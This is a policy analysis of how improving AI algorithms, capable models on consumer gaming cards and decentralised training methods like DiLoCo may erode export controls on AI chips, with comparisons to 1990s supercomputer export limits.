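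The estimates are far apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only 1.6 a year, with the training data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, so it also counts gains from better data. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is a factor of 10, with a likely range of 2 to 50, though he admits that he might give a different number on another day.

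A simple check supports the middle of the range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. That is a halving about every nine months. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the figure may not apply to frontier models.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

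In an earlier paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where the gains come from. They trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. All the improvements together made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other studies' estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold, while Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000-fold over the same years.

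Most of the gap seems to come from scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. In the experiments, a transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching an easy target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By extrapolation, even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2023. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text also helps big models more. With these two changes, the total gain rises to about 3,360 times, within a factor of seven of the older estimate.

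This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as K3. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data, which Ho thinks explains much of the progress. He notes that AI improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

If the result holds for large models, chip controls do more than the 8-month figure suggests. A developer with few chips would gain less from a new method than one with many, and would also have trouble finding such methods, because an idea that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small test. Some of the measured progress also came from companies running a few old ideas on ever bigger clusters, so progress could slow if the clusters stopped growing.

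### A worked example

Suppose that an ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that the compute needed for it halves every 8 months:

1. Four years are 48 months, which is enough time for six halvings.
2. Six halvings divide the requirement by 64, so the ability then takes about 1.6 × 10^24 operations.
3. At full theoretical speed, 10^26 operations keep 20,000 H200s busy for about two months. After four years, about 310 H200s can do the job in the same time.

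About 760 H200s, the threshold in the November 2026 rule, would now take more than four years to do this training. After four years of improvements in methods, the same chips could do it in 24 days.

The answer depends heavily on which estimate is right. The last column below gives the time until 760 H200s could train the ability in two months.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after four years | Time until 760 H200s are enough |
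|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 1.6 × 10^24 | just over 3 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10 times | 10^22 | 17 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 8 × 10^18 | 10 months |

The value in the third column of the last row is hard to believe, because a single H200 could perform that many operations in about two hours. MIRI's figure describes how quickly others catch up with a recent ability, and gains that fast presumably run out well before four years have passed.

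Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Four more years at that rate would multiply the compute in the largest run by 625, from 10^26 to about 6 × 10^28 operations. The old ability would then take one 40,000th of that compute.

That growth can't go on forever. The cost of the largest runs rises 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would cost 150 times as much in four years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs are taking up a growing share of the supply or lasting longer. Epoch AI nevertheless expects these trends to continue until 2030.

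### The price of running a model

The price of using a finished model has fallen even faster than the cost of training one. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. For other levels of ability, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, prices for equal performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. These figures stop in early 2025, so they don't cover the latest models.

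The price of AI can fall without any drop in the number of chips needed, because companies may have cut their profit margins or bought cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a calculation in which Gundlach and others tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining efficiency gain is about a factor of 3 a year, much less than most of the headline figures.

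Newer reasoning models also use up some of the savings because they write long chains of thought before they answer, so a single question can take far more computing than it did in 2022. Still, greater efficiency weakens chip controls, because the same chips can run more copies of a model like K3 at once.

### Why AI keeps needing more compute

A cipher needs a small, fixed amount of computing, which an office workstation could already supply in 1989. Using a thousand times as much computing to encrypt a letter would have gained nothing, so users had no further reason to want special hardware.

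With AI, a developer who buys more compute still gets a better model. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model in September 2026 scored 166. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and this gain has stayed nearly constant over a very wide range of compute. A developer with 760 H200s has about one twenty-sixth as much compute as a developer with 20,000, so with equally good methods its model would score about 21 points lower. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, which would put the smaller developer roughly eighteen months behind.

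In Pilz, Heim and Brown's model, the money a developer spends on compute buys a certain number of operations, which produce a certain level of performance. Better chips improve the first step, and better algorithms improve the second. Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also lets everyone, including the biggest spenders, get better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

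They illustrate this with three developers, a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, who all want to build AI with the same new ability. The large company gets it first. After more progress the medium-sized company can afford it, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large company has moved on to something better. In practice its lead may grow, because large companies keep increasing their spending and no longer publish their best methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

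The lead that comes from having more compute shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and improving on that doesn't require a cluster of H200s. For such tasks, chip controls have already weakened, as export controls on encryption did when it moved to software. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that small developers catch up in the long run even at the frontier, as long as the whole field shares at least some of the gains in efficiency. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that leaders would lose ground if extra compute brought quickly diminishing returns. The index shows little sign of that so far.

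### Dangers that need only a fixed level of ability

The leaders' advantage is not reassuring if a danger arises at a fixed level of ability. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough, and once that ability is cheap, a large company's 30-point lead makes no difference to them.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their better models to protect potential victims, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They don't expect this to work everywhere, because even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

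Chip controls can only delay dangers of this kind. By the estimates in the table, an ability that takes 20,000 H200s to train today could be trained on 760 between ten months and seven years from now. Published weights can shorten the wait to a few months, and someone who downloads them doesn't have to pay for the training. As long as companies such as Moonshot publish their best models, these abilities will spread faster through published weights than through falling training costs.

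The same arithmetic affects any rule that counts chips or operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. With efficiency improving threefold a year, about 1,000 were enough two years later, so inspectors trying to catch such training would have had to watch much smaller clusters.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more and more small companies that can't afford to comply. He adds that reasoning models escaped several thresholds because the people who wrote those rules hadn't foreseen how much later training could add. Regulators would therefore have to keep changing the threshold, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Ball would rather regulate the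 leading companies as a whole than individual models.

### The dispute over controlling chips

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policy is a mistake because it rests on the false assumption that an AI system is dangerous mainly because of the compute that went into it. Their best examples are military. Ukrainian forces run models with only millions of weights on small Nvidia computers about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Someone in China has put together a dataset for training a program to pick out radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. They also mention that Chinese companies trained strong language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules.

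The military examples show that some dangerous AI never needed many advanced chips, but they don't show that frontier models can do without them. DeepSeek's case is also less clear than it looks, because the chips that complied with the rules were still powerful data-centre processors. Either the export limit was set in the wrong place or DeepSeek used its chips very well, and probably both.

Gupta and Reddie have a better point about politics. Washington never defined what counts as turning AI into a weapon, so it had no fixed standard for judging changes to the rules. When the government decided to allow H200 chips into China, the debate was mostly about industry and competitiveness. Gupta and Reddie want officials to judge systems by what they can do and what people intend to do with them, and to keep testing them for dangerous abilities. That is a sensible way to decide what to worry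 about, but officials can only test a system they have access to, whereas they can refuse a licence for chips before anyone has trained anything.

People who think compute is still decisive accept that it is getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that monitoring the largest users of compute addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", because new dangers will probably appear in the largest models first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), comparing AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons and urging governments to track them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes the more cautious argument that criminals could probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but that this would not stop governments from controlling the most powerful models.

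A third group would keep chip controls and add other measures. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint because of smuggling and better algorithms, but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. It recommends combining limits on training compute with checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud and what they ask, since getting around all of these at once is harder than getting around one. Gomes lists more measures, from safeguards in the chips to legal liability for companies that deploy a modified model, and finds that no single measure deals with every threat.

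Much of this dispute is about which dangers matter most. Gupta and Reddie are right that limits on frontier chips do almost nothing to stop a targeting program that runs on a drone. Compute still matters a great deal when governments or companies compete to have the best model. Adding layers helps most between these cases, with models that are dangerous but still too big for most people to run. It can do little about weights that someone has already downloaded and runs on their own chips.

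### Whether AI could speed up the research

People did most of the research behind these estimates. If AI systems took over that research, efficiency might improve much faster. If the time it takes for the required compute to halve fell from eight months to just under three, there would be 18 halvings in four years. A single H200 could then train a model in less than five days to the ability that initially required 10^26 operations. Nobody knows whether methods that efficient exist.

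AI already does some AI research and development. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of this work at the company in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against human researchers rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

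AI can do a quarter of the research without speeding it up by a quarter. Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help before progress began to feed on itself. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI keeps improving faster and faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. It happens if three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

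1. The percentage gain in efficiency from 1 percent more research effort. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they use 1.
2. The proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the number they don't know.
3. The points gained on the index each time efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. They use 6.5, from the effect of extra training compute.

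The second number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9 percent a point, so progress isn't feeding on itself yet. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated. If the real gain is less than twofold, the figure drops to about 4 percent or less.

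This is reassuring only if efficiency triples each year. If it grows tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each new point to help more than the last. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows what companies would need to measure.

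### Whether the research would run out of compute

Even very good AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. If that is typical, a million AI researchers with few chips would produce many ideas that nobody could test properly.

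There is some direct evidence that AI agents doing research run into limits. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but made hardly any more progress after spending a few thousand dollars on computing. Human experts kept finding improvements for longer, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. This was one task, and the curve of the agents' progress against spending came from a single run.

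Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report on how the need to divide up work and combine the results might hold back millions of AI researchers, even if they had enough chips.

Other evidence is weaker than it seems. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that only experimental compute drives better algorithms. This assumption rules out a runaway acceleration, so the paper's forecast can't count as evidence against one. A study of how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

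Developers can also work around a shortage of chips. Improving training data may take fewer large experiments than developing new model designs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that today's methods may work best at large scale because companies with growing clusters had no reason to look for methods that work well at smaller scales. Researchers limited to a fixed number of chips might find methods that suit them. Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to look for such methods, and Chatham House credits DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips.

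Ho thinks limited compute would probably slow automated research a lot, but not enough to rule out a runaway acceleration. In an August 2025 survey, AI experts gave a 20 percent chance that the combined growth rate of training compute and efficiency would triple by 2029. Forecasters with a good record on other subjects gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before Claude led a quarter of any kind of work at Anthropic, and they might give higher figures now.

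At first, automated research would probably make chips more valuable, because the company with the most chips could run the most automated researchers. Compute limits the pace even in Anthropic's scenario of an AI that fully improves itself, which The Decoder summarises in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

If this research produced a method that needed few chips, a leak of that method would seriously weaken chip controls. The company that found it would have strong reasons to keep it secret. But a training method would be harder to protect than a frontier model's weights, which fill a large disk, because the idea behind it may fit on a few pages. An employee could remember it and take it to a new job abroad. The National Research Council made a similar point about cipher algorithms in 1996.

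## Whether ordinary hardware could replace controlled chips

Chip controls could also weaken if hardware that needs no licence became good enough to do the same work. Personal computers came to do the work of cipher machines and, more slowly, of supercomputers. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of computers above a certain speed, much as it now does with AI chips.

### The speed limit for computers

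From 1991 to 2006 the Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence for machines above a set rating, because weapons designers used fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions and develop military aircraft. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, the limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992. There had been only a few supercomputers in the world until then, and American companies had made almost all of them. Over the next ten years, presidents raised the limit seven times:

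| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is nearly a thousandfold increase. Ordinary computers improved almost as much. By 2004 most new desktops were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

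Officials based the limit on what manufacturers would soon be selling. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. The administration chose a limit of 28,000, which the Commerce Department called "a realistic and enforceable control level" in the Federal Register (2000).

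This approach had little to do with the computers' military uses. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention the often-repeated example of the F-22 fighter, which American engineers designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, computers at or below that level could handle 98 percent of the Defense Department's own military computing, according to *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* by the General Accounting Office (2002), Congress's auditor. The office calculated that figure from Defense Department information. Defense officials told the auditors that the new limit was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control.

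### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers could also connect many cheap computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, the General Accounting Office (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit was 28,000. The limit applied to each machine separately, so an exporter could ship all the parts without a licence. A research centre in India already had such a cluster. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

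Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data around by hand. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single high-performance computer. The State Department nevertheless argued in 2002 that clusters had made high-performance computers impossible to control.

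The auditors also seem to have changed their emphasis. In 2000 they argued that clusters made the limit ineffective. Two years later they objected to raising it, because China and others could now buy machines that those countries had found difficult to build. Both points can be true, because a cluster could reach a high theoretical speed and still perform poorly on problems whose parts constantly depend on one another.

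The industry's forecasts were too optimistic as well. The administration justified the limit of 190,000 by saying that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. When the auditors contacted the companies in 2002, only Unisys was making one, and some of the others had no plans to. In 1998, the auditors had similarly reported that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. So officials sometimes gave up control before ordinary hardware had caught up, largely because manufacturers told them it soon would.

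The government dropped MTOPS in April 2006. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) also removed the section of the export rules on high-performance computers. The new measure counted only calculations on long, precise numbers and gave extra weight to the specialised processors in some supercomputers. It mostly ignored clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that a cluster connected by Ethernet, the usual office network, had the rating of its fastest computer, however many computers it contained.

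In the guide's examples, a Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors had a rating of about 6.4. The same number of equally fast processors in 1,024 ordinary servers linked by Ethernet had a rating of 0.006, about a thousand times lower. Cray's special network accounted for the whole difference. Officials had in effect stopped trying to control computing power in general and concentrated on the few machines that ordinary parts could not easily replace.

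The AI chip rules share one weakness with MTOPS. The auditors complained that MTOPS depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast it could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. The main threshold for AI chips, total processing performance (TPP), also measures only calculation. But unlike the computer controls of the 1990s, the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres adds up the performance of all the chips that serve Chinese customers, so a data centre can't get around it by using many weaker controlled chips.

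### Frontier abilities on a gaming card

The closest thing to a personal computer for AI is a PC with a good graphics card. Nvidia designed these cards for games, but they do the same kind of arithmetic as its data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one such card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500.

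The gap depended on the test. It was about six months on an index that combines several tests, just over seven months on two sets of difficult exam questions, and more than twelve months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The LM Arena gap was shrinking because the small models were improving faster there than the frontier models.

The newest figures suggest that small models have kept up. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the company's index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, matching GPT-5 at low effort. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the Qwen3.5 family in February 2026, so the gap was about six months. It would be somewhat longer compared with GPT-5's highest setting.

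Memory decides whether a model fits on the card. With Epoch AI's assumptions, the calculation for Gemma 4 goes like this:

1. The model has about 31 billion weights. After compression to 4 bits, each takes up 0.54 bytes on average, including some overhead, so the weights need about 17 gigabytes.
2. The card also has to store intermediate results for the text the model is working on. For 8,000 tokens (pieces of text), or roughly 6,000 words, that takes about 7 gigabytes.
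3. Other software takes about 2 gigabytes.

The total is 26 gigabytes, which fits in an RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. Compression may make a home user's copy slightly worse than the model Artificial Analysis measured.

Such a model is easy to install. Gomes mentions Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that let people run compressed models on their own computers. Someone who is content with last year's frontier ability can therefore get it from a model at home, and restrictions on data-centre chips make little difference to them.

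### What the benchmarks miss

Small models probably look better in these tests than they are in practice, because developers can train them for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models of all sizes with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. A similar correction would put models that run on gaming cards about a year or more behind.

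Small models also store fewer facts. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, a summary of the April comparison, notes that they were less accurate on knowledge questions. Qwen3.5 27B fits on a gaming card, yet the same summary reports that it beat GPT-5 at medium effort by 55 to 46 on tasks that require a model to act as an agent.

The card may still be unable to handle the longest agent tasks. Reasoning models could already write 20,000 tokens in a single answer in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that the intermediate results for that much text take up about 16 gigabytes. Gemma 4 would then need about 35 gigabytes and Qwen3.5 27B about 33, so neither would fit on the card. An agent that works for hours on a large program has to process far more than 20,000 tokens. There are ways to save memory, and a user can also move part of the model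 into the PC's ordinary memory, but moving it there makes the model much slower.

Kimi K3's uneven results are another reason for caution. The model is about a hundred times as large as these models and comes close to the frontier at programming, but it falls far behind at hacking. A model on a gaming card can probably be uneven in the same way.

Benchmarks also measure one copy of a model, but much of a data centre's value comes from running many. With Gemma 4 loaded, an RTX 5090 has about 13 gigabytes of memory left, enough for one 8,000-token conversation but not two. A company that wanted to run a thousand agents at once would need roughly a thousand cards. As with K3, the number of copies someone can run still depends on how much hardware they can get.

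Small models may also take longer to catch up with the newest large ones. In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Osman predicts that in roughly 18 months a model running on one RTX 5090, a gaming card, will match GLM 5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May 2026 estimate that the best open models were four months behind the closed frontier. Together, these figures imply a gap of nearly two years between the frontier and a gaming card. Osman's figure is one practitioner's forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that the gap will always be six months.

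### Gaming cards and the export threshold

The RTX 5090 is controlled hardware. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a figure that assumes the card can skip many zeros. Without that assumption the figure is half as large, and multiplying it by 4 bits gives a TPP of about 6,700, well above the main threshold of 4,800. The rules are milder for chips not meant for data centres only if their TPP is below 4,800. For China, Nvidia made a slower version, the RTX 5090 D, with a TPP of about 4,750.

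By this measure, a gaming card has more than 40 percent of the performance of an H200. But it has less than a quarter of the memory, and it lacks the fast direct connections that let H200s work together like one large chip. A room full of gaming cards, a bit like the clusters of the 1990s, has a high theoretical speed but is much less useful for work in which processors constantly exchange data.

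The threshold has stayed at 4,800 since 2023, while gaming cards have continued to improve. If it stays there, a growing share of the cards that ordinary gamers buy will be controlled. Officials will then have to choose, as they did in the 1990s, between raising the threshold and licensing a consumer product. So far they have let Nvidia sell slower cards in China, which works as long as Chinese gamers accept them and no Chinese company offers something better.

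### Why training normally needs one place

The small models that run on gaming cards still come from companies with large clusters. Gaming cards could fully replace controlled chips only if people could also train models on them. One proposed way to do this is decentralised training, in which machines in many places train one model together over ordinary internet links.

In normal training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. At every step, each group processes a different portion of text and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then average their results so that all copies make the same change before the next step. Each step therefore requires them to exchange about as many numbers as the model has weights, and a training run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

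Take a model with 72 billion weights:

1. At 2 bytes per weight, one set of changes is 144 gigabytes.
2. An internet connection of 100 megabits per second carries 12.5 megabytes per second, so sending the changes takes 11,520 seconds, or more than three hours.
3. For 100,000 steps, the sending alone would take over 36 years.

A data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second can send the same data in about three seconds. This is why developers put their chips in one building and spend so much on the network between them.

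### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around the problem in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo, lets each site work alone most of the time:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for, say, 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. It then compares its weights with the ones it started from. The difference sums up all 500 steps.
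4. The sites exchange these differences, average them, and use the average to update the shared model. Then they start the next round.

In experiments with eight sites, the results were as good as with normal training, although the sites communicated 500 times less. The models were small, with at most 400 million weights. Later versions of the method also compress the differences, often to 4 bits or fewer per weight, and can send them while the chips work on the next steps.

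A 4-bit update for the model with 72 billion weights is 36 gigabytes, which takes 48 minutes to send over the same 100-megabit connection. Spread over 500 steps, that averages about six seconds a step, compared with more than three hours. If the calculations for one step take longer than six seconds, the slow connection hardly matters.

Updates for larger models take even longer to exchange. With K3's 2.8 trillion weights, the update would be 1.4 terabytes and the exchange would average nearly four minutes a step. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would cut that to about 22 seconds, which seems manageable.

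Memory is the bigger obstacle for people with gaming cards. DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, and training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips also store the latest changes to the weights and a record of earlier ones. A model with 72 billion weights therefore needs about 1.15 terabytes at every site, which would take at least 36 RTX 5090s or nine H200s. K3 would need more than 300 H200s per site, which is already a small data centre.

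Some researchers are trying to split a single model between machines over the internet, so that no participant has to hold all of it. The company Pluralis reported in 2025 that it could train models with billions of weights on cheap graphics cards over connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. Models of that size are far below frontier scale, but this approach is closer to what gaming PCs would need to replace data centres.

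### The largest runs so far

The American company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in November 2024. Its partners trained the model on three continents, using up to 112 Nvidia H100s. In March 2026 a group called Covenant AI published Covenant-72B, the largest run of this kind up to then, in which anybody with suitable hardware could take part. The rule of thumb that training takes 6 operations per weight and token gives the following totals:

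| Model | Weights | Training text | Operations | Compared with a run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | About 1,700 times smaller |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 210 times smaller |

The last column understates the gap to the largest training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, roughly a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B took. Covenant AI reported that its model did about as well as centrally trained models with similar compute. This suggests that the method works at this scale, but the models in that comparison were not frontier models.

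Both projects also relied on data-centre chips. They showed that these chips don't all have to be in one building, but not that developers can train without them. About 47,000 RTX 5090s working at full theoretical speed would take two months to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Gamers own far more cards than that, so supply is not the problem. In practice, developers would need several times as many, because chips rarely reach their theoretical speed in training. The memory problem would also remain.

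Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Decentralised growth will probably slow, but if both rates continued, decentralised runs would gain fourfold on frontier runs each year and close a thousandfold gap in about five years. The first projects were easy to scale up because they were tiny. Another twentyfold increase from Covenant-72B would require a group of volunteers or small companies to assemble thousands of data-centre chips.

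Adding sites also brings diminishing returns, because the copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and averaging them loses some of the progress. Google researchers found in 2025 that this loss shrinks as models grow, but they tested only models with up to 10 billion weights, and nobody has published a test at frontier scale.

The leading companies can use decentralised training too. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, and a company that can't get enough electricity at one site has reason to connect several. For the next few years, it may therefore help owners of large clusters at least as much as people with a few graphics cards.
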